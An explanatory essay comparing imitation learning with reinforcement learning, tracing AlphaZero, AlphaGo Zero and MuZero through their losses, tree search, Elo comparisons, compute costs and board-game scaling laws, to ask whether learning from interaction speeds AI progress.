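# Does learning from interaction speed up AI progress? From AlphaZero to reasoning models

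## Learning from examples and learning from consequences

In machine learning, programs acquire a skill from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The part that learns in most current AI systems is a neural network, a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes these numbers a little at a time so that the network's output scores better on some measure. In *imitation learning*, the network scores well when it reproduces examples, such as the moves of chess players or the sentences of human writers. In *reinforcement learning*, it scores well when its own actions lead to a good result, such as a won game or a correct answer.

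Reinforcement learning is decades old, but two successes have drawn it into the debate about how fast AI is advancing. DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go, starting from only the rules. Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of thought before answering, and they learn partly from whether their answers are correct. Both cases suggest that a system might improve faster, or further, by learning from the results of its actions than by copying people. Whether it does depends on the kind of results it learns from and on what "faster" means.

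### The two objectives

Both methods train a *policy*, which is a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. A chess policy takes in a position and gives each legal move a probability. A language model is also a policy. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) treats the question plus the answer written so far as the situation, and the next token (a word or a piece of a word) as the action. An *attempt* is one try at a task from start to finish (the literature also uses "episode", "trajectory" and "rollout").

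Suppose White has two plausible moves in a chess position, retreating a knight or giving up a rook for an attack. Among club players who reached this position, 70% retreated the knight and 30% gave up the rook. White goes on to win 40% of the time after the retreat and 60% after the sacrifice. These numbers are invented, and the quality of later play is held fixed, but they are enough to show the difference between learning from examples and learning from consequences.

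For imitation learning, each recorded game supplies a pair: the position, and the move the player chose. The quantity that training tries to make small, the loss, is

$$L(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy π, with its current parameters θ, gives to the action *a* that the person took in situation *s*. If the player retreated the knight and the policy gave that move a probability of 20%, the loss (with natural logarithms) is 1.61. At 70% it is 0.36, and at 100% it would be zero. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, derives the formula from the probability that the policy would have chosen every move in the expert's record. That probability is a product with one factor per move. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, which is easier to compute with, and the minus sign means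 that maximizing the probability minimizes the loss.

Across all the club games, the loss is lowest when the policy's probabilities match how often the players chose each move, 70% and 30%, regardless of who won.

Language models are first trained with the same loss. In *pre-training*, the network reads a vast body of mostly human writing and predicts each next token. The loss is minus the log of the probability it gave to the token the writer used. Pre-training produces a *base model*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses "post-training" for everything after pre-training. Some of post-training is also imitation. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect good answers to typical requests and train the model to minimise the same loss on them.

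Reinforcement learning needs two more ingredients. One is an *environment*, which is whatever the model acts on and gets feedback from: a game, a computer system, a proof checker, the physical world. The other is a *reward*, a number that scores an attempt. Training then tries to make this quantity large:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

The expected reward is the average reward *r* that the policy receives over many tasks *x*, drawn from a collection *D*, and many of its own attempts *y* at them. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, as in *Select and Improve* (2026), the expected reward is the share of attempts that succeed.

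Suppose the policy in the chess example starts from the club players' habits and plays the position out to the end many times, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Its expected reward is initially 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46. Always playing the rook sacrifice would raise that to 0.60, so reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards it, although most players in the database avoided it.

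Imitation learning and reinforcement learning have more similar training steps than their formulas suggest. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write out both steps in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, and both contain a term for the direction in which to change the parameters to make a given answer more probable. Imitation learning applies this term to the expert's answers, while reinforcement learning applies it to the model's own answers and multiplies it by each answer's reward. If rewards are either 1 or 0, the simplest form of reinforcement learning amounts to imitating one's own successes. If every attempt fails, every reward is 0 and the parameters do not change. A model therefore has to succeed occasionally for this kind of training to improve it, which is one reason the starting model matters so much to the pace of later progress.

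### Data, signal and ceiling

In imitation learning, people produce the data, so the supply is limited to what they have recorded. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) gives this as a reason to learn without human examples, since for some problems human knowledge is too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. A reinforcement learner produces its own data and can continue as long as someone pays for the attempts.

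Self-made data also covers the situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to. A policy trained only on expert play has seen only the situations experts get into. One small error takes it somewhere unfamiliar, where it errs again, and the errors compound. Santana describes a remedy called DAgger, an algorithm that uses no reward. The learner acts, and an expert then labels every situation the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken. In a kart-racing game, this method produced fewer failed laps than plain copying did. Some of the benefit of "learning by doing" therefore comes from practising on one's own mistakes, and would remain even if a person were still showing the learner what to do.

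The signal also differs, since a recorded move is evidence of what a person did and a reward is evidence of what worked. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes Maia, a chess program that uses the AlphaZero design but was trained on human games instead of games against itself. It predicts the move a human will play rather than the best move. Maia has nine versions, each trained to match players in one rating band, so playing better than that band would have counted as a failure. Each version was best at predicting players near its own band.

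If the aim is to win, the reward is a more relevant signal than a game record, but it carries less information. A game record provides a move to learn from at every turn, while the reward is one number for the whole game. Because a won game can easily include bad moves, a system has to average results over many attempts to learn whether, for example, a sacrifice is better than a retreat.

The teachers' skill may also limit a system that learns from examples. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the paper that introduced AlphaZero's immediate predecessor AlphaGo Zero, wrote that human data "may impose a ceiling" on what a system can reach. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when the ceiling holds. They proved that a model that perfectly imitates many experts can't beat the best of them if it picks actions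 in proportion to the probabilities it has learned, because it reproduces their average. The proof makes the simplifying assumption that each expert is equally likely to have supplied the answer in any situation. If the model instead picks its most probable action nearly every time (practitioners call this a low temperature), it is in effect taking a majority vote among the experts, which can produce better decisions than any one of them.

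Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess models that learned only from records of human games, with a cap on the players' ratings. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not play better than its data, which the paper links to a lack of diversity in that dataset. Voting cancels mistakes that differ from player to player, but not mistakes that most players share. In the invented position, a majority vote among the club players retreats the knight every time and wins 40% of its games, while the players themselves win 46% because they don't all retreat it. Imitation therefore has a limit, which is somewhat above the level of the typical teacher and sometimes above that of the best.

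Whether reinforcement learning escapes the ceiling depends on where the reward comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made chatbots agreeable to use, people judge the model's answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. The reward model then "serves as the environment" (*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, 2026). The language model is formally learning from consequences, but the consequence is a prediction of human approval. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an essay forecasting that AI systems will learn mostly from their own interactions, Silver and Sutton object that a system cannot discover a better strategy if the people rating it don't recognise the strategy as better.

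### Three things that go by the name of experience

"Learning from experience" covers at least three arrangements, and evidence from one does not carry over to the others without further argument.

The most favourable environment is a perfect simulator. The rules of chess fit into a short program, and that program is the whole environment, so nothing that happens in it can differ from real chess. It accepts any legal move, computes the exact result, identifies the winner without error, and can start again from any position. Silver and Sutton list the successes of reinforcement learning in such settings, from backgammon to StarCraft, and describe the problems as closed, with single, precisely defined rewards.

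Most training of reasoning models relies on a *verifier*, a program or rule that automatically checks whether an answer is correct. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training language models, Verma (2026) distinguishes programs that evaluate answers, such as a test that runs a piece of code, from models that learn to evaluate them from human preferences. In the simplest case, as in *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026), the reward is 1 if the answer extracted from the attempt equals the known answer, and 0 otherwise. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) notes that the comparison can be looser than an exact text match, so that 0.5 can count as correct where the answer key has 1/2.

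A verifier checks work but doesn't supply a world to explore, so somebody has to supply the problems, usually with an answer or a set of tests attached. This can still be very effective where problems are plentiful and the checking is exact. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics, began with around a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and then, according to Silver and Sutton, generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. The boundary between verifiers and simulators is not sharp. A coding agent acts in a computer system that responds to every command, as a game does, but its reward may come from a handful of tests at the end.

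The third arrangement is the physical and social world, which is what most people have in mind when they talk about experience. Silver and Sutton propose rewards from measurements such as a user's resting heart rate, a student's exam results or the level of carbon dioxide in the air. People can be part of this environment too, for example by eating a cake and reporting how it tastes, rather than judging the recipe by reading it. Rewards based on consequences are not limited by the rater's judgement, but they take as long to arrive as a cake takes to bake or a school term takes to finish. Nobody can rerun the term from week three with the same pupils and a different lesson plan, let alone do so a million times. *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, a news article in The Decoder about Silver and Sutton's essay, suggests that the biggest challenge outside board games and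 certain mathematical tasks may be generalisation, particularly for problems without a clear right or wrong answer.

### Three meanings of pace

A claim that reinforcement learning is "fast" can refer to how much a system's score rises per hour or per training step within a single run. AlphaGo Zero is the standard example. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report that after 36 hours of training it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and had trained for several months. This comparison describes the speed of a run, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the learning method, because the two programs differed in network design as well as in their use of human games.

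Pace can also mean how much capability a system gains per unit of computing, and by that measure the same run looks rather different. In three days AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, calculating for about 0.4 seconds before every move. If a game lasts some two hundred moves, that comes to roughly twelve years of calculation, which fit into three days only because many games ran at once. With a hundredth of the hardware, the same algorithm would have taken most of a year. Whether twelve years of machine time is a lot depends on how much computing the alternatives need, which a learning curve plotted against hours doesn't show.

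Outside the laboratory, the most important measure of progress is how quickly the best available systems improve from year to year. This pace depends on the learning method, but also on how much money developers spend, how good their starting models are, how many usable problems they can find and how widely a skill learned in one place transfers to others. If spending grows quickly enough, the pace can rise even while each unit of computing yields less improvement. A method can also excel in its own domain without increasing the overall pace. Silver and Sutton, both strongly committed to reinforcement learning, write that this happened after AlphaZero. The game-playing systems did not carry over from simulation to open-ended reality, they say, and researchers largely set the approach aside in favour of models that learned from human text, which were much weaker at Go but could do many other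 things.

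## How AlphaZero learns a game from its rules

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are two versions of one algorithm. Silver and colleagues published AlphaGo Zero, which plays only Go, in 2017. Later that year, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a more general version that also plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Both programs learn without a human teacher. Each uses a search that looks ahead from the current position, and trains a network to predict what the search will recommend.

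### The loop

A single neural network does the learning. It takes in a position and produces two outputs. One is **p**, a probability for every possible move, which is the policy. The other is *v*, a prediction of the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The network starts with random parameters, so at first both outputs are meaningless. Training then repeats four steps:

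1. Before each move, the program runs a tree search that uses the network to decide which continuations to examine. The search returns **π**, a second set of move probabilities, which is usually better than **p**.
2. The program picks a move according to **π**, then does the same for the other side, and so on until the game ends.
3. The rules determine the result *z*, which is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and, in chess and shogi, 0 for a draw.
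4. The program stores every position with its **π** and *z*. Training draws positions at random from recent games and adjusts the parameters so that **p** moves towards **π** and *v* moves towards *z*.

The adjusted network then guides the search in the next games. In the first games, the network's outputs are close to random, so the search that relies on them is little better than the network alone. But the rules decide the result of each game, so the network still has correct results to learn from. Positions just before the end of a game should be the easiest to predict. Once *v* is roughly right for those, a search that starts a few moves earlier can find moves that lead to the good ones, and the predictions gradually become useful for earlier positions too.

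Training makes this loss small:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi} \cdot \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared difference between the actual result and the predicted result, *v*. Since the same kind of position leads to wins in some games and losses in others, the *v* that minimizes this term on average is the average result.

The second term multiplies the logarithm of each move's probability in **p** by that move's probability in **π**, adds up the products and changes the sign. It is smallest when **p** equals **π**.

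The third term is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, multiplied by a small constant *c* (0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero). It discourages large parameters, which helps stop the network from memorising particular games.

The second term is the imitation loss from the previous section, with the search in place of the human expert. When Silver and colleagues trained a network on human games for comparison, they kept the formula, set **π** to 1 for the move the person had played and gave the first term less weight. AlphaZero therefore learns its moves by imitating its own search, which uses the network and improves as the network does. The reward enters through *v*, which the network learns from the results of games and the search uses to judge which continuations are promising.

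### How the search chooses what to examine

AlphaZero chooses each move using Monte Carlo tree search, with 800 simulations per move compared with 1,600 in AlphaGo Zero. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position the search hasn't examined before. The network evaluates that position once, and the search uses the resulting value, *v*, to update the average value of every move along the line. Earlier Go programs also played fast games to the end to estimate who was winning, but AlphaGo Zero relies on the network's estimate instead.

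At each position along the way, the simulation takes the move *a* with the highest score:

$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

*Q* is the average value found so far after this move, *P* is the probability the network gave it, and *N* is the number of simulations that have taken it. The sum is the number of simulations that have taken any move from this position, and the constant *c*<sub>puct</sub> sets how much the search explores. The first part of the score favours moves that have turned out well, while the second part favours moves that the network gave a high probability and the search has rarely tried. As a move collects visits, the second part shrinks and the score depends more on *Q*.

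The search then derives **π** from the visit counts. In the simplest setting, a move's probability is its share of all the simulations. A single overestimate can give a move a high average, but the move gets many visits only if its average stays high as the search goes deeper.

### One position with invented numbers

In the earlier chess position, White can retreat a knight or sacrifice a rook. Suppose that partway through training, the network assigns 70% to the retreat and 30% to the sacrifice, in line with the club players' preference. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every evaluation is −0.2 after the retreat and +0.2 after the sacrifice. These values match the earlier winning chances of 40% and 60% if there are no draws. The exploration constant is 1.

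| | Knight retreat | Rook sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Network's probability **p** | 70% | 30% |
| Average value *Q* | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Visits after 10 simulations | 3 | 7 |
| Visits after 100 simulations | 16 | 84 |
| Search probability **π** | 16% | 84% |
| **p** after some training | 60% | 40% |

After ten simulations, the retreat's score is −0.2 + 0.7 × √10 / 4, or about 0.35. The sacrifice's is 0.2 + 0.3 × √10 / 8, or about 0.32. The eleventh simulation therefore tries the retreat, even though its average value is lower so far, because the network gave it a higher probability and the search has tried it only three times. The search returns to the retreat less often as the simulations continue. By the hundredth simulation, the sacrifice has 84 visits, and with AlphaZero's 800 simulations it would have about 94% of them.

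Training now moves **p** towards **π**. One update changes the network only a little, partly because the same parameters are also used for millions of other positions. Suppose that after some training, the probability **p** gives the sacrifice has risen from 30% to 40%. The second term of the loss has then fallen from 1.07 to 0.85. Its minimum is 0.44, which it would reach if **p** matched **π** exactly. The next search of this position starts from the improved probabilities. With the same evaluations, it gives the sacrifice 87 of its 100 visits and can look further ahead along that line.

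Training also changes the prediction *v*. A player who follows the network's original move probabilities scores 0.7 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 0.2 = −0.08 on average. The program's games follow **π**, so they average 0.16 × (−0.2) + 0.84 × 0.2, or about 0.14. Training moves *v* towards that figure, so the network learns to estimate how good the position is for a player who uses search.

### Why the network can learn from its own search

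The search can improve the network, even though it relies on the network's own evaluations, because it applies them to later positions. The network may rate a move highly even though it loses the queen two turns later, yet rate the position after the loss as bad. The search then uses that low rating to lower its rating of the original move. If a line reaches the end of the game, the search uses the exact result instead of the network's estimate.

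AlphaZero's search also averages the network's evaluations over many positions, and Silver and colleagues point out in their preprint on AlphaZero that errors tend to cancel out in such an average. They contrast this with alpha-beta search, the usual method in chess programs, which assumes best play by both sides and passes the value of a single line back to the current position, along with the network's largest errors.

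In Go, search made AlphaGo Zero much stronger than its network alone. The final network, playing its most probable move without any search, was rated 3,055 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. With five seconds of search per move, the same network was rated 5,185. This gap remained after 40 days of training the network to match its searches. The network could improve without closing the gap, because every improvement in the network also improved the search.

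The search can still be wrong about a particular move. If the network gives a good move almost no probability, the search may barely explore it, and **π** then gives it too little probability as well. To counter this, AlphaGo Zero mixes random noise, with a weight of 25%, into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that any move may be tried. For the first 30 moves of a training game, it also picks moves with probability proportional to their visits, instead of always choosing the most visited one. In the example, it would still retreat the knight in 16% of such games.

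### What the program starts with

The preprint lists the knowledge about each game that AlphaZero uses:

- It has the complete rules, in the form of a perfect simulator.
- It has an encoding of the board and the moves. In chess, the input is a stack of 119 eight-by-eight grids, which show where each type of piece stands now and stood in the previous seven positions, along with castling rights and move counts. The output covers 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program sets the probability of illegal ones to zero.
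- It has the typical number of legal moves, which sets the form of the exploration noise, and a maximum game length.

The rules let AlphaZero's search try a move, see what follows and take the move back, hundreds of times before each real move. They also determine who won. In Go, the scoring rules that people use are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their borders, so Silver and colleagues used a variant called Tromp-Taylor scoring for training.

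AlphaZero starts with no human games, no table of openings or endgames, and no information about what a queen is worth. Stockfish, the conventional chess program that was its main opponent, had hand-designed measures of material, pawn structure and king safety, along with an opening book and tables of perfect endgame play. Earlier Go programs had a built-in rule against filling in their own "eyes", the empty points that keep a group of stones alive. AlphaGo Zero had to learn that filling them is usually a blunder.

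People still designed the learner. The network's architecture came from image recognition, and its grids match the board's grid. For AlphaGo Zero, the researchers also tuned the search settings with a network from a preliminary run. "From the rules alone" accurately describes the information the program had about the game, but its designers also drew on their knowledge of training networks.

AlphaZero needed less tailoring than its predecessor:

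| | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction *v* | Chance of winning | Expected result, including draws |
| Board symmetry | Rotates and reflects positions, which gives eight times the data | Makes no use of it, since chess and shogi lack it |
| Network that plays the training games | The best so far; a new one must win more than 55% of a 400-game match to replace it | Always the latest |
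| Search settings | Tuned for Go | The same for all three games, apart from the noise |

Most of these changes removed something specific to Go, while the loop and the loss stayed the same. The algorithm can be run on other games, but skill at one game doesn't carry over to another. The researchers trained a separate network for each game, and the one that learned chess cannot play Go.

### What emerged from self-play

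AlphaGo Zero's play developed in stages. After three hours of training, it captured stones greedily, much like a human beginner. By 19 hours, its play reflected influence, territory and the life and death of groups. It also discovered *joseki*, the standard corner sequences of professional play, and later dropped some of them. At ten hours, its most frequent corner sequence included a weak move. At 47 hours, its most frequent sequence was one that professionals often play, and it later came to prefer a previously unknown variation.

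AlphaGo Zero did not always learn Go concepts in the order people do. A ladder is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones, sometimes across the whole board. Beginners learn about ladders in their first lessons, but Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in training. They don't explain the delay, but one plausible reason is that a person can see the repeating pattern and skip to the end, whereas a search has to follow the chase move by move and will rarely reach the end unless the network already suggests the right moves.

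In chess, AlphaZero independently discovered the twelve most common human openings, those with more than 100,000 games in an online database, and played each of them frequently in training. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, 2018) reports that in shogi, AlphaZero often played one of the two most common human openings but rarely played the other, departing from it on the first move.

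Players who share openings may still judge positions very differently. To compare AlphaZero's judgments with human concepts, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, saved copies of the network throughout a training run of a million steps and fed each copy positions from human games. They then tested whether a simple linear formula could read concepts such as threats or king safety from the network's internal activity. Many concepts became much easier to read from about step 32,000 onwards. Early on, the difference in material was the main predictor of the network's *v*, and king safety and mobility became important only later. AlphaZero's development did not retrace the history of human chess, but a second training run developed in a very similar way, which suggests that the order depends more on the game and the algorithm than on chance.

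McGrath and colleagues could tell from the network's activity whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so the network had learned to look at least one move ahead without any search. Training it to match the search's **π** would encourage this, because **π** already reflects the consequences of each move. They acknowledge that the network doesn't necessarily use every concept that can be read from it, since the formula may pick up something that only correlates with the concept.

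Self-play also went beyond human knowledge. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) compared AlphaZero's games with human ones and found features that the human games lacked. The study extracted some of the unfamiliar concepts and tested whether four of the world's top grandmasters could understand and apply them after studying example positions. The rules of chess determine, in principle, which moves are good in every position, and self-play uses computing power to work some of this out, whether or not humans already knew it.

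### MuZero learns its own model

MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, does without the rules inside the search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, identify three places where AlphaZero's search relied on them: to compute the position after a move, to list the legal moves, and to recognise the end of a game. MuZero replaces all three with a learned model, which has three parts:

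- A representation function turns what the program has observed, such as the board or the screen of a video game, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
- A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward.
- A prediction function takes a hidden state and produces **p** and *v*, as AlphaZero's network does.

The search runs entirely on hidden states. A hidden state only has to support correct predictions of moves, values and rewards, and need not contain enough information to redraw the board. To train the model, the program takes a stretch of recorded play and feeds in the actions it took. It then compares the predictions for the starting point and each of the next five steps with what the searches recommended and what happened. The loss is AlphaZero's plus a term for the error in the predicted reward. Illegal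 moves need no special treatment within the search, because the network soon learns not to suggest moves that never occur in the games it trains on.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Its learned model of Go was accurate enough to use in much longer searches than those in training, which took about a tenth of a second. With up to ten seconds per move, MuZero still played as well as AlphaZero did with the real rules. On Atari video games, longer searches raised scores only slightly, and the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this may be because the learned model was less accurate for Atari.

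"Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model" describes MuZero as working without knowledge of the game rules. That is true of its planning, but the real game still supplies the legal moves in the current position, carries out the move MuZero chooses and provides the reward. MuZero no longer needs an environment that can take moves back. That removes one obstacle to using the method outside games, but MuZero still learns from a great deal of real play. Its best Atari results took 20 billion frames per game, which is more than ten years of playing at 60 frames a second. Another version, which went back over old play with newer versions of the network, used 200 million frames, or about 39 days. Its median score was about seven times that of a human tester, compared with about twenty times for the full version.

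## How much of AlphaZero's speed came from learning without human games

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned fast without human games, but the absence of those games may not explain their speed. When DeepMind dropped the human data, it also changed the network, the search and the training procedure. Its researchers compared AlphaGo Zero with three players that had learned from people: a network trained only to imitate them, and two earlier versions of AlphaGo. Each of the three differed from AlphaGo Zero in more than its training data.

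### The Elo scale

The Elo scale turns the results of games into ratings. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, give the usual formula for the score that player *i* can expect against player *j*, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0:

$$E_i = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

Here *r* is a player's rating, and only the difference between two ratings matters. Every 400 points of lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 91% and a lead of 1,200 gives 99.9%.

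A program's rating also depends on the other players in the rating pool. Programs that play only closely related programs tend to get unrealistically high ratings. Silver and colleagues therefore included AlphaGo's matches against the human champions Fan Hui and Lee Sedol when they rated the finished versions.

### An imitator with the same network

In the closest of the three comparisons, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture to predict the moves in human games from KGS, an online Go server. After three days it predicted the human move in 60.4% of test positions, better than any earlier program. It also played better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero at first, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training.

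The imitator still predicted human moves better, getting 54.3% right on a separate set of professional games, against 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero after three days of training. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, reached 51.3%, so it came a little closer to professional play as it grew stronger. According to the manuscript's text, the imitator also predicted the winners of those games better, but the manuscript's table lists a lower error for the three-day AlphaGo Zero (0.177) than for the imitator (0.207).

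This experiment holds the architecture fixed, which makes it the best evidence that self-play led to stronger Go than imitating human games did, but it has two weaknesses. The KGS games were amateur games, so the imitator learned from players of modest strength. The two programs also needed very different amounts of computing. The imitator needed only the network updates, because people had already played its games. AlphaGo Zero had to generate its own, and at 1,600 simulations per move, the 4.9 million games of its three-day run took about 1.6 trillion simulations. Its updates used 1.4 billion positions (700,000 batches of 2,048), so it ran roughly 1,100 simulations for every position it learned from.

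Silver and colleagues conclude that pure reinforcement learning takes "just a few more hours to train" than learning from human experts. That is true of elapsed time, but the extra computing was enormous. Human games gave the model that imitated them a faster start with much less computing, and the self-play model overtook it by using more.

### AlphaGo Lee and the new architecture

After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0 under the same conditions as the 2016 match against Lee Sedol. It played on four TPUs (chips Google designed for neural networks), while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

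AlphaGo Lee's policy network first learned from human moves, but its value network, which judged positions, learned from games the program had played against itself. The program also used handcrafted descriptions of the board and quick simulated games. AlphaGo Zero used neither, and its network had a different design.

To measure how much network design mattered, Silver and colleagues trained four designs on the same two million self-play games and gave each AlphaGo Zero's search. Two used AlphaGo Lee's plain convolutional layers, and two used residual blocks, in which a shortcut adds a block's input to its output, making very deep networks easier to train. In each pair, one design had separate networks for policy and value, as AlphaGo Lee did, and the other used a single network for both.

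Residual blocks improved the rating by over 600 points. The residual networks were also much deeper, with 39 layers against 12, so the shortcut connections alone don't explain that gain. Merging the policy and value networks added around another 600 points. It slightly reduced the accuracy of move prediction, but it improved the value estimates and saved computation during the search.

With a lead of 1,200 Elo points, a player loses about one game in a thousand and has a 90% chance of winning a hundred in a row. The new architecture could therefore have produced the 100–0 result against AlphaGo Lee by itself, so that score doesn't show how much human data had limited AlphaGo Lee. The experiment doesn't show how much the same changes would have helped a program that learned from human games, though, since all four networks learned from AlphaGo Zero's games.

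### AlphaGo Master

AlphaGo Master is a better comparison, because it already had the new design. Silver and colleagues write that it used the same architecture, learning algorithm and tree search as AlphaGo Zero. Its training began with human games, though, and it kept AlphaGo Lee's handcrafted features and quick simulated games. They rated the finished versions in a tournament with five seconds per move:

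| Version | Best-known result | Started from human games | Hardware | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui, October 2015 | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol, March 2016 | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

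AlphaGo Zero's rating is 327 Elo points higher than Master's, which predicts a score of 87%. In a separate match with two hours per player, AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games.

AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Master, which started from human games, had already closed 1,119 points of that gap, or 77%. Only the remaining 327 points came with the removal of human data, and that step also removed the handcrafted features and the simulated games.

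Even the 327 points may not be a fair measure of those changes. The paper's Methods section doesn't give the size of Master's network or how long it trained. The version of AlphaGo Zero that beat Master had 40 residual blocks, twice as many as the three-day version, and had played 29 million games. If Master's network was smaller, that would explain part of the gap. The only hint about training time is a footnote in Silver and colleagues' later preprint on AlphaZero, which says Master and AlphaGo Zero both trained for about 100 times as long as the 8 hours AlphaZero took to pass AlphaGo Lee at Go. That would be roughly a month each, so the lengths may have been similar.

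Master also shows that learning from human games does not have to limit a program to human strength if reinforcement learning follows. It was first trained to copy human moves, and it later won 60 games in a row against the best human players.

### What four hours of training cost

AlphaZero's best-known speed figure comes from chess, where it overtook the champion program Stockfish after four hours of training. Stockfish relied on hand-designed chess knowledge and did not learn by imitation, so this result compares self-play with hand engineering. Silver and colleagues report no chess program trained on human games for comparison.

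The four hours also needed a great deal of hardware. As Silver and colleagues report in *Science*, 5,000 first-generation TPUs generated the games, and 16 newer ones trained the network. Multiplying the 5,000 chips by the hours gives the price of each milestone:

| Game | Program overtaken | Hours | Chip-hours of self-play | Time on a single chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shogi | Elmo | 2 | 10,000 | 1.1 years |
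| Chess | Stockfish | 4 | 20,000 | 2.3 years |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 30 | 150,000 | 17 years |

AlphaZero played its matches on a machine with four of these chips. That machine would have needed about seven months to generate the training games used for the four-hour result.

Training hours are an unreliable measure of learning speed, even between two runs of the same algorithm. In the preprint, AlphaZero passed AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours and 165,000 training steps. The run reported in *Science* took 30 hours but only 74,000 steps.

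According to the preprint, AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in its nine hours of training. At a steady rate, it would have played about 19 million before it passed Stockfish. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play 182,500, about one hundredth as many.

AlphaZero gained a solid but not huge lead over Stockfish in chess. In a match of 1,000 games, the fully trained AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It scored 57%, a lead of about 50 Elo points, although frequent draws between strong chess programs compress the scale. It also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. In Go, after 13 days of training, AlphaZero won 61% of its games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

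### How rating grows with computing

DeepMind's runs show only a few points on the curve of playing strength against training compute. Tracing its shape requires training many players with different amounts of compute, which is practical only in smaller games. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, did this for Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had them play one another. He set the top of the strength scale using a program that plays perfectly on these boards.

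On every board, the best rating for a given amount of compute stayed flat near random play, then rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, and flattened again at perfect play. On the rising part, ten times the compute added about 500 points. Larger boards shifted the curve toward more compute, with each extra row and column multiplying the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

Jones explains that, at this slope, a player with twice its opponent's computing wins about two thirds of the games. The same player would win two thirds of the time in a game of chance where each player draws one random number per unit of computing and the highest number wins. Jones suggests that training may work a little like this, with each player having a pool of strategies proportional in size to its computing, but he treats the similarity in win rates as a possible coincidence.

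Neumann and Gros found the same straight line in Connect Four and in Pentago, where players try to line up five pieces on a board whose quarters rotate. Their line is much less steep:

| | Hex | Connect Four and Pentago |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained from ten times the computing | About 500 | About 220 |
| Expected score with twice the opponent's computing | About 70% | About 59% |
| Computing needed for a 400-point lead | About 6 times | About 66 times |

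The percentages are calculated from the Elo formula and the measured slopes, which is why the figure for Hex is slightly above Jones's two thirds. Neumann and Gros don't know why the slopes differ, but they mention the type of game and the design of the networks as possible reasons.

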